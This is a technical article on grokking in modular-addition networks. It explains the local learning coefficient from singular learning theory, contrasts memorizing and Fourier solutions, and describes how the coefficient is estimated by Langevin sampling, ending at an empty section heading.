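# Learning coefficients of memorizing and rule-based solutions in grokking tasks

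## Delayed generalization and the local learning coefficient

Grokking is delayed generalization in neural network training. The network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples early but does no better than chance on unseen ones. Long after training accuracy has plateaued, it starts to answer the unseen examples correctly too. Researchers mostly study grokking on small arithmetic tasks, especially modular addition, where there are few possible inputs and the rule that determines the answers is known.

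Singular learning theory offers one way to compare the network before and after the change. The theory, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its central quantity near a given set of weights is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Roughly, λ is higher when the region around those weights where the loss stays almost the same is smaller.

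### The task and the grokking curve

Modular addition takes two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and returns the remainder of a + b after division by p, where p is a fixed whole number, usually a prime. The whole task fits in a table with p rows and p columns, which has 9,409 cells when p = 97. The experimenter picks a fraction of the cells at random for training and holds back the rest for testing.

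In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) encode each pair (a, b) as a vector of length 2p, with a 1 at the position for a in the first half, a 1 at the position for b in the second half, and zeros elsewhere. The target is a vector of length p with a single 1 at the correct answer. This encoding doesn't indicate that 5 is next to 6, so the network can learn the order of the numbers, and the fact that they wrap around, only from the training cells.

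Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described grokking, in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings, on tables for a range of operations. Their best-known curve is for division modulo 97 with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out cells barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The loss on those cells rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. The choice of division over addition matters less than it seems, because every nonzero remainder modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number. Division of nonzero remainders modulo 97 is therefore subtraction modulo 96 with the elements relabeled, and the network receives only the labels.

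The length of the delay depends on the share of the table used for training. For a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training share was around 25 to 30 percent, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training, more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other interventions. Networks also generalized without it, as in the run behind the million-step curve, where the team left it out to show how late generalization can start. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized within the number of steps allowed, even with 95 percent of the cells to train on.

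Later experiments confirmed that grokking depends on such settings. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues reproduced it for addition modulo 67 with a single layer of 24 neurons. They also trained over a thousand small models on a simpler task, deciding whether the first three of thirty binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, models only memorized; with more, they generalized after a delay; with still more, training and test loss fell together; and with too much, they failed to learn. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. An explanation based on the geometry of neural network weights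 therefore covers at most some cases of grokking.

### Two solutions with the same training loss

A grokking network first fits its training pairs and only later generalizes. Its weights after the first stage are a memorizing solution, which reproduces the training pairs as a lookup table would and fails on other pairs. On modular addition, the later weights are typically a Fourier solution, which computes the sum with sines and cosines and so also works on pairs outside the training set. Training loss is close to zero for both solutions, so its value doesn't distinguish them, but its shape around each one might. Does the rule-based solution sit at a more degenerate point, where more changes to the weights leave the training loss unchanged?

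Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking, found that noise in the optimizer helped generalization in their runs. They thought the noise might steer training toward flatter minima, and they planned to test whether measures of flatness track generalization. Cullen and colleagues expressed the idea in terms of singular learning theory. In their account, the network moves from a memorizing basin with a higher LLC to a generalizing basin with a lower one. A basin is a region of weight space around a solution in which the loss stays low.

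Comparing the two coefficients requires first choosing a loss. The theory is normally about the population loss, the average over the distribution that produces the data, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet stresses in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. For modular addition, that is the average over all p² cells, where a memorizing solution has a high loss and need not be a minimum. To study its λ, one has to use the loss on the training cells, treating them as all the possible data. Both coefficients then describe the same function of the weights at two different points. The drawback is that neither depends directly on what the network does with a test pair.

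### The volume law

Let w₀ be a point where the loss L has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and the rate is what matters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a theorem of Watanabe's to a neighbourhood of a single point. As ε goes to zero,

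V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity. The theorem assumes a loss that is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point, and it guarantees that λ is a positive rational number. A lower λ means a volume that shrinks more slowly, so at any small enough tolerance there is more room.

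Three loss functions illustrate what the law identifies. Each depends on two weights that lie between −1 and 1, and we examine each at the origin.

For L = w₁², the low-loss region is the strip where |w₁| < √ε. The strip is 2√ε wide and 2 long, so its area is 4ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Only w₁ contributes to λ, because the loss doesn't depend on w₂.

For L = w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

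For L = w₁²w₂², the region is a cross where |w₁w₂| < √ε. Any w₂ is allowed when |w₁| < √ε, and otherwise |w₂| must be less than √ε/|w₁|. Integrating the allowed length of w₂ over w₁ gives an area of 2√ε (2 + log(1/ε)). The power of ε is 1/2, as for the strip, but √ε is now multiplied by a logarithm, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Loss | Region | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁶ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
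| w₁² | strip | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | disc | 0.000314 | 0.00000314 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | cross | 0.224 | 0.0316 | 1/2 | 2 |

Cutting the tolerance ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the strip by a factor of 10, the disc by a factor of 100, and the cross by a factor of about 7. The cross's factor approaches 10 only as ε gets much smaller, because the effect of the logarithm fades slowly. This is one reason to be careful with exponents estimated at a finite tolerance.

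When the loss is a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂) and so on, λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k), and m counts how many weights tie for it. For example, Lau and colleagues give w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4. Other losses need a change of variables first, and Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that one exists for any analytic loss. λ is then the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) among the new variables, where 2k is the variable's power in the loss and h is its power in the volume factor of the change. For the disc, put w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and the volume factor is |u|, so k = 1 and h = 1, and λ = 2/2 = 1 as before. Finding such a change of variables for a real network is very hard, so exact values of λ are rare.

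If the loss is a quadratic bowl in all d weights, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Twice the LLC is therefore the effective dimension, which equals the number of parameters in a non-degenerate model and is smaller in a degenerate one. The LLC can also be interpreted in bits. The number of bits needed to specify the low-loss region inside the ball is log₂ of the ball's volume divided by the region's volume, and Lau and colleagues note that for m = 1, halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits.

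Curvature affects only the constant c. The bowls w₁² + w₂² and 100w₁² + w₂² differ tenfold in low-loss area, but both have λ = 1. Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates also leaves λ unchanged, because it stretches volumes near the point only by bounded factors. Flatness measures based on second derivatives can change under such transformations. For example, in a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it changes the second derivatives but not the function the network computes.

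### The half-rank rule

For squared loss there is a way to get λ without computing volumes. List every number the network outputs on the training data as f₁(w), …, f_M(w), with targets y₁, …, y_M. With N training pairs and p outputs for each, M = Np. The loss is L(w) = ½ Σ (fᵢ(w) − yᵢ)², and a zero-loss point w₀ is one where every output equals its target. Let J be the Jacobian at w₀, the matrix with M rows and d columns whose entries are the derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. A small step δ changes the outputs by about Jδ, and so

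L(w₀ + δ) ≈ ½ |Jδ|².

If J has rank r, the outputs change at first order along r independent directions and not along the other d − r.

Suppose that the rank is also r at all points near w₀. The constant rank theorem of calculus then supplies smooth coordinates x₁, …, x_d in which the outputs depend on x₁, …, x_r alone. The loss lies between two constant multiples of x₁² + … + x_r². The low-loss region is therefore, up to constant factors, a ball of radius √ε in r dimensions times a box of fixed size in the other d − r, with volume proportional to ε^(r/2). Hence

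λ = r/2 and m = 1.

The strip and the disc are the cases r = 1 and r = 2. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves the rule by a similar argument for networks with polynomial activations. Cullen and colleagues obtain r/2 for any network replaced by its linear approximation around the initial weights, where the rank is automatically constant. They also show that if the loss depends on the weights only through a smaller set of quantities, and the map from the weights to those quantities has full rank, then λ can be computed using those quantities instead of the weights. If the loss is an ordinary bowl as a function of those quantities, λ is half their number.

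The rule lets us compare the two solutions by counting the independent ways a small change in the weights can alter the network's outputs on the training pairs. This number cannot exceed Np or d. When it equals Np, each output on each training pair can be changed independently of the others.

Where the rank drops at w₀, r/2 is only a lower bound on λ. We can take r outputs whose derivatives are independent and use their errors as the first r coordinates. Dropping the other squared errors can only lower the loss, so the true low-loss region lies inside one of volume proportional to ε^(r/2), and λ ≥ r/2. Directions in the null space of J may still change the outputs at second order. In the cross, for example, the output is f = w₁w₂ with target 0. Both derivatives vanish at the origin, so the rank there is 0, but λ is 1/2.

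λ is also at most (d + r)/4. Along a direction in the null space of J, the outputs change at second order or slower, so the loss grows at most like a fourth power and the direction adds at most 1/4 to λ. The d − r such directions therefore add at most (d − r)/4 to the r/2 from the remaining directions. The cross attains this bound. For polynomial networks, Graziani tightens it by replacing d with the number of weights minus the dimension of the architecture's built-in symmetries, except at points where the architecture itself degenerates.

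A network with one hidden neuron illustrates the difference. Suppose it computes ba²x² from an input x, with weights a and b. Graziani uses this family, with a general power in place of the square, to show that λ can fall at one particular function. If the target is the zero function, the loss is proportional to a⁴b², and setting either weight to zero solves the task. At a = 1, b = 0, the rank is 1 and λ = 1/2. At a = 0, b = 1, the rank is 0 and the loss behaves like a⁴, so λ = 1/4. The network computes the same function at both points, so λ depends on the weights and not only on the function. The set of solutions is a smooth line near each point, but the half-rank rule also requires the rank to match the number of directions that leave the set. It fails at the second point because the rank is 0 and there is one such direction.

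This argument requires squared loss. Many grokking experiments, including the one by Pearce and colleagues, train with cross-entropy, which for one-hot targets approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. No finite weights then reach exactly zero loss, so the rule does not apply without modification.

### Free energy

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to use λ rather than some other measure of flatness. After n examples, the posterior density of a set of weights w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)), where φ is the prior density and L is the average loss on those examples. The free energy F of a basin is minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) over the basin, so a basin with lower free energy has more posterior probability.

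The volume law gives the size of the integral. Take out the factor exp(−nL(w₀)), and what remains is an average of exp(−nε) over the excess losses ε present in the basin. Only excess losses up to about 1/n contribute much, so the integral is close to a constant times V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm,

F = n L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

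Lau and colleagues derive this expansion for random samples, assuming that no other minimum with the same loss in the neighbourhood is more degenerate than w₀. The prior must be positive at w₀ and otherwise affects only the bounded terms.

When two basins have the same loss but different coefficients, λ₁ and a smaller λ₂, the first terms cancel. The ratio of the second basin's weight to the first's is then n^(λ₁−λ₂), times a constant and possibly a power of log n. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the second basin's advantage by 10^(λ₁−λ₂). Once n is large enough, the basin with the lower coefficient has more weight, whatever the constants are. In a finite sample, the constants, which include the curvature that λ leaves out, can still determine which basin has more weight.

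When two basins have different losses, the loss difference eventually outweighs the difference in coefficients, because n grows faster than log n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that basin A's loss is 0.01 lower than basin B's and its coefficient is 50 higher. Ignoring the bounded terms, the posterior favours B, the more degenerate basin, until 0.01n exceeds 50 log n at about n = 54,500, and favours A after that. As Murfet explains in Filan's interview, a Bayesian learner usually moves in this order, towards lower loss and higher λ as it sees more data. In the proposed account of grokking, λ instead falls while the training loss is already close to zero.

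Watanabe also proved that the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n, which is why λ is called the learning coefficient. The λ in this formula refers to the loss over the distribution of the new data. The formula therefore does not predict the test accuracy of a memorizing solution, whose λ describes only the training cells.

Another gap between the formula and a training run is that n counts examples, while a grokking network sees the same N pairs throughout training. Cullen and colleagues therefore distinguish the question of which basin a Bayesian learner would prefer from the question of when gradient descent moves from one to the other. The free energy bears on the first question. Murfet says that no rigorous argument yet extends conclusions about Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent, and treats the resemblance between the two as something to check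 by experiment.

### Program length and description length

Two older measures of simplicity, program length and description length, often come up alongside λ. Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes a given function in a fixed programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on the function. Addition modulo 97 takes one short line of code. For a table of 97² answers chosen at random, almost certainly no program is much shorter than the list of answers, which takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits a cell, or about 62,000 bits. Description length is the number of bits needed to send a model and then the data encoded with that model's help. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-part code. The sender first transmits a probability distribution p, then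 each data point x using log₂ 1/p(x) bits, so a good model takes some bits to send but saves bits on every example. The redundancy of the code is how much longer it is than an encoding of the data with the true distribution. If sender and receiver agree on a network architecture beforehand, the length of the first part depends on that architecture, whereas program length depends only on the function and the language.

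## What a lookup table and a Fourier circuit require of the weights

The same network, with the same number of weights, can implement either a memorizing solution or a Fourier solution. The memorizing solution is a lookup table, so its weights must encode a separate answer for each training pair. The Fourier solution places the p numbers at equal steps around a circle, where adding b is a rotation by b steps and p steps make a full turn.

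### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) reverse-engineers the three-step algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo p = 113. The algorithm depends on a whole number k, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.

1. The network turns a into two values, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b.
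2. It multiplies these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. With A = 2πka/p and B = 2πkb/p, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2, with weights cos(2πkc/p) and sin(2πkc/p).

Take p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, so that each step around the circle is 72 degrees. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The number 4 sits at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809 and a sine of −0.182 + 0.769, or about 0.588. Those are the coordinates of 144 degrees, where the number 2 sits, and 3 + 4 does leave remainder 2. The scores are:

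| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

Steps 1 and 3 only look up or add fixed values. Step 2 is the difficult one for a network because it requires multiplying values that depend on a by values that depend on b.

### Why networks use several frequencies

The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. It is 0.691 in the example but shrinks quickly as p grows. At p = 53, the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/53), which leaves a margin of about 0.007. For prime p, changing k doesn't widen the margin, because it only changes which wrong answers score highest.

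Adding the scores from two frequencies widens the margin because their closest wrong answers differ. At p = 53, the two neighbours of the correct answer each score 0.993 for k = 1 but 0.675 for k = 7. The sum of the two scores has a margin of 0.33, almost fifty times the margin of either alone. With all 26 distinct frequencies added, the correct answer scores 26 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

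He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* by building networks for p = 23 with 128 neurons of fixed size and varying only the number of frequencies. The cross-entropy loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. A network could also enlarge a small margin by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalizes that. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason their network for addition modulo 67 ended up with four frequencies.

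The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Sums of the five corresponding scores explained 95 percent of the variance in its outputs, and removing any one frequency raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the outputs lowered the loss by 70 percent.

The loss function affects how many frequencies a network needs. Under cross-entropy, a few frequencies that give a good margin are enough. A network trained with squared loss needs every frequency to match the targets exactly on the whole table, because the 0-and-1 target pattern contains all of them in equal amounts.

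### Gromov's explicit weights

A transformer's attention layer can multiply values that come from different inputs. A plain two-layer network cannot do this directly, but it can square a sum, and (cos x + cos y)² contains the product 2 cos x cos y. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this to write down weights that solve the task in a network with squared activation and no biases. The network has 3Kp weights, where K is the number of hidden neurons.

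Each neuron gets a frequency k and two random phases, φ and ψ. Its weights are

- cos(2πka/p + φ) from the first input,
- cos(2πkb/p + ψ) from the second input,
- cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ) to output c.

Write x and y for the angles in the two input weights. The neuron computes

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

Multiplying this by the output weight produces nine waves. In one of them, ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the phases cancel. The other eight keep phases that vary randomly from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel in the sum over a wide layer. If the neurons cover the frequencies evenly, the remaining waves sum to K/2 at the correct answer and to about zero elsewhere.

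The cancellation improves with width. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, evaluated the construction at p = 97. Average accuracy was 20 percent with 16 neurons, 62 percent with 32, 96 percent with 64 and 99.97 percent with 128. With ReLU instead of squaring, the same weights needed 512 neurons to reach 99.99 percent. According to Gromov, the extra neurons repeat the same frequencies with different phases and add no new features.

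Gromov trained networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, an optimizer that includes weight decay, and in both cases found periodic weights whose phases approximately satisfied the cancellation condition. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the construction, because training can tune the phases, which the construction leaves random. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the construction to multiplication and to sums of more than two numbers, and reports that training produces similar weights for these tasks. These results do not explain why training produces such weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not produce Fourier features just because they can represent modular addition.

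### Clocks and pizzas

Different weights can implement the rotation in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm from the 113 transformer the "clock". They found another, the "pizza", in networks for addition modulo 59 whose attention they had held constant. The pizza algorithm averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The score becomes

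|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first doesn't depend on c, so both algorithms choose the same answer, but it shrinks the margin when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. For p = 59, k = 1 and a − b = 29, the first factor is 0.027. At k = 2 it is 0.999 for the same pair, so a second frequency can compensate where the first gives a small margin. Zhong and colleagues saw this effect in one pizza network, which got 32.8 percent of the pairs right when restricted to a single circle of input values and 91.4 percent with three circles. Some other networks arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves and used neither algorithm.

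A similar factor appears in two-layer networks that use the same weights for both inputs. Pearce and colleagues prove that five evenly spaced neurons with squared activation solve the task at a single frequency, with score cos²(π(a − b)/p) · cos(2π(a + b − c)/p). He and colleagues show that if such a network uses all frequencies, it also produces two false peaks, at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the correct one when a and b differ. In the nine-wave calculation, equal input weights mean φ = ψ, which removes the phase from two more waves. The correct answer still scores highest, but the outputs no longer match the 0-and-1 targets of squared loss.

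"The Fourier solution" is therefore a family of solutions. Its members agree on the answers but need not have the same λ.

### Memorizing with random features

A wide network can memorize its training data without training its hidden layer. If the hidden weights stay fixed at their random starting values, the activations of the K neurons on the N training pairs form an N × K matrix H. For each answer c, the output weights v must satisfy Hv = y, where y lists the targets for c. This gives N linear equations in K unknowns. If the rows of H are linearly independent, which requires K to be at least N, a solution exists for any y, including random labels.

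The nonlinearity makes independent rows possible. Without it, a neuron's activation would be a number that depends on a plus a number that depends on b. Such sums span only 2p − 1 dimensions, far fewer than the p² cells. Squaring adds products of the two numbers, and enough random products of this kind span the space of all possible tables.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) reports a grokking experiment in which the output weights changed sharply first and the hidden weights followed later. The network had 2,048 hidden neurons and trained on 2,016 pairs, 40 percent of the table for p = 71. Tian calls the first stage lazy learning and proves that, while the hidden layer stays fixed, the output weights converge to the solution of a penalized least-squares problem.

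Such a fit should do worse than guessing on unseen pairs. With random hidden weights, two pairs have similar activations, on average, only to the extent that they share a number. The training pairs most similar to an unseen pair (a, b) are therefore those in the same row or column of the table. None of them has the answer a + b, because changing only one number always changes the sum. To a first approximation, the fit therefore favours wrong answers over the correct one.

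### How table-like is the early phase?

Swaroop's results fit this prediction. The networks had one layer of 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 30 percent of the table for p = 97. When they first reached 99 percent training accuracy, they got essentially none of the roughly 6,590 held-out pairs right, averaged over 15 runs, while guessing would get about 68. The networks also reached 99 percent training accuracy when Swaroop replaced up to 30 percent of the labels with random wrong ones, which no rule for addition could reproduce.

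He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the table at p = 23 and mapped its errors cell by cell. At the end of memorization, the network was right on every training pair (a, b) and its mirror image (b, a), and wrong on all the others. It got the mirror images right because it used the same weights for both inputs. This raised test accuracy to about 70 percent, so a test score well above chance doesn't rule out memorization.

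Nanda and colleagues tested which frequencies the outputs relied on. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, training loss fell even when they removed the final solution's five frequencies from the outputs, but it stayed high when they kept only those five. The early fit therefore made little use of the later algorithm, which developed gradually between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, before test accuracy jumped. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes grokking this way.

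However, the hidden weights can contain part of the algorithm before the network gets any held-out pairs right. Swaroop took networks that scored zero on held-out pairs, read off each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, and replaced the weights with ideal waves of equal amplitude. The rebuilt networks got 85 percent of the held-out pairs right. The same procedure gave about 1 percent when applied to random weights, so the information came from training. Keeping the networks' actual amplitudes and biases lowered the accuracy considerably, and the procedure failed for networks with tanh activation. Swaroop and colleagues also saw that by the end of memorization, each neuron had developed a dominant frequency mixed with noise at other frequencies. They call this state a perturbed Fourier solution.

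These findings are compatible because Nanda and colleagues measured what the outputs depended on, while Swaroop measured what the weights contained. Periodic weights also don't guarantee generalization. Pearce and colleagues report that a small model, trained without weight decay, began to generalize and then went back to memorizing while its input weights were periodic. The LLC of a checkpoint from the early plateau therefore can't be assumed to be that of a pure lookup table. The checkpoint behaves like a table on unseen pairs, but its weights may already be partly organized for the Fourier solution.

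### The p versus p² count

Researchers usually expect the Fourier solution to have a lower λ because it stores fewer values than a lookup table. A table holds one entry per training pair, so its size is proportional to p² for a fixed training share. No entry determines another. Gromov notes that there are p^(p²) possible tables and that grokking is impossible on the overwhelming majority of them. A Fourier solution with F frequencies needs a cosine and a sine for each number at each frequency, which makes 2Fp values for the inputs and another 2Fp for the outputs. For p = 113 and five frequencies, the total is 2,260 values, compared with 3,831 training pairs in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues. If p doubles and F stays the same, the number of Fourier values doubles and the number of table entries quadruples.

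With all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, 2Fp is close to p², so the Fourier circuit has little advantage over the lookup table by this count. It still needs fewer neurons. Tian shows that 2p − 2 hidden neurons are enough for an exact Fourier solution with complex-valued weights, while a network that devotes one neuron to each pair needs p². A frequency, a few phases and a height are enough to describe each Fourier neuron, so the total number of these values is again proportional to p. But a network can also memorize with fewer neurons than pairs. Pearce and colleagues' 24-neuron network memorized its training pairs before it generalized.

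A larger problem is that λ, by the half-rank rule, is half the number of independent ways the training outputs can change, not the number of stored values. In a random-feature table with K ≥ N, the output weights alone can change all Np outputs independently, so λ = Np/2. At the size of Tian's experiment, λ is about 71,600 for a table with 2,016 entries. For a fixed training share, λ grows like p³, rather than like p² as the number of entries does.

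The count can also mislead for the rule-based solution, because an algorithm may need few neurons while the network uses many. Consider a network with squared activation that has to compute x₁² from two inputs, on data that distinguish the terms x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². One neuron is enough. Small changes to its three weights alter the output only by multiples of x₁² and x₁x₂, so the rank is 2 and λ = 1. Three neurons can compute the same function as

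x₁² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² − x₂².

Small changes to the neurons' output weights can now alter all three terms independently, so the rank is 3 and λ = 3/2, even though the function hasn't changed. Surplus active neurons can therefore raise λ, up to a limit set by the number of independent changes detectable from the data.

Trained networks often have such a surplus. When He and colleagues trained 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23, the neurons shared eleven frequencies and had similar magnitudes, although the squared-activation construction would need only 55 neurons, five per frequency. In Swaroop's ReLU networks, about 233 of the 256 neurons had clearly periodic weights after grokking. With squared activation, about 47 percent of the neurons ended up with input weights close to zero. A squared neuron whose input weights are exactly zero cannot change the outputs at first order,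 so it adds nothing to the rank. The λ of a Fourier solution therefore depends partly on how many surplus neurons lose their input weights during training.

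## How the coefficient is estimated

Exact values of λ are rarely available for real networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at the trained weights, take many small random steps nearby and record how much the loss rises on average. At a degenerate point, many steps barely change the loss, so the average rise is small. Lau and colleagues, who presented the method at the 2025 AISTATS conference, convert this rise into an estimate of λ, written λ̂. The estimate depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the network.

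### From sampled loss to λ̂

Let w₀ be the trained weights and L the average loss on n examples. The method samples weights w with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w₀|²).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the density penalizes loss. The localization γ pulls samples back towards w₀, because λ describes only the region around that point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L over the samples − L(w₀)).

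The free-energy calculation explains why this procedure returns λ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the integral of exp(−nβL) over a basin is proportional to exp(−nβL(w₀)) (nβ)^(−λ). The derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to nβ is minus the average sampled loss, so that average is about L(w₀) + λ/(nβ). Subtracting L(w₀) and multiplying by nβ leaves λ.

If the multiplicity m is above 1, the logarithmic factor lowers the estimate by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). For m = 2, the reduction is 0.29 at nβ = 30 and 0.20 at nβ = 160. Cullen and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate at several values of β and extrapolating to remove the error.

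The usual choice, β = 1/log n, comes from Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, which the online guide *learning coefficient estimation* describes as the foundation of current methods. The free energy is about nL(w₀) + λ log n, and n times the average sampled loss is about nL(w₀) + λ/β, so the two agree when β = 1/log n. This agreement matters for estimating the free energy, but any β works for estimating λ alone as long as nβ is large enough.

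The theory behind λ uses a ball with a sharp edge, whereas γ imposes a gradual pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that, in practice, γ should let the samples cover the minimum of interest without reaching neighbouring ones.

### Running the sampler

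The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from w₀, it repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2)(−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w₀ − w)) + noise,

where ε is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε for each weight. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term moves them towards w₀, and the noise spreads them out. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

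A sequence of such steps is a chain. Its first samples lie too close to w₀ and their loss is too low, so the experimenter discards them as burn-in. Running several independent chains from the same w₀ shows how much the estimate varies by chance.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, because even a slow upward trend can mean that λ̂ is much too low. To detect steps that are too large, they compute the probability that a stricter sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, would accept each step, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95.

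### A soft count of stiff directions

For a quadratic loss, λ̂ has an exact formula. Let xᵢ be the displacement from w₀ along direction i and hᵢ ≥ 0 the curvature in that direction, so that

L = L(w₀) + ½ Σ hᵢxᵢ².

The sampling density is then a product of independent Gaussians, in which xᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average rise in loss is ½ Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and so

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ).

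The true λ counts ½ for every direction with positive curvature, however small. The estimate counts close to ½ only where the curvature is well above γ/nβ. It counts ¼ where the curvature equals γ/nβ and almost nothing where it is much smaller. λ̂ is therefore a soft count of the directions stiffer than about γ/nβ. With γ = 5, one direction contributes:

| Curvature h | nβ = 2 | nβ = 30 | nβ = 160 | True λ |
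|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting β = 1/log n gives nβ = 160 for 1,124 training pairs, which make up 40 percent of the table for p = 53.

Unlike λ, λ̂ depends on the size of the curvature, so a single estimate can't distinguish a degenerate direction from one with small but nonzero curvature. For example, a direction along which the loss grows as x⁴ contributes ¼ to λ. With γ = 5 and nβ = 30, it contributes 0.19 to λ̂, the same as a quadratic direction with h = 0.1. Raising nβ to 160 separates them, with the quartic direction contributing 0.22 and the quadratic one 0.38.

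This effect may explain a result in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025), which fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points. If there are enough points to determine the coefficients, λ should be half their number, because different coefficients always give different polynomials. The estimates were lower, and narrower ranges of inputs lowered them further. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs creates singularities, but soft directions would also lower the estimates. Between −1 and 1, x⁸ and x¹⁰ are so similar that trading one for the other changes the loss very little. For half the squared error, the curvature in that direction is about 0.0006. With γ = 1, as in this experiment, and β = 1/log n, a direction this soft adds 0.02 to the estimate instead of 0.5. On two-layer linear networks,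 Lakkapragada got a curve only 11 to 13 percent below the theoretical one.

### Step size and chain length

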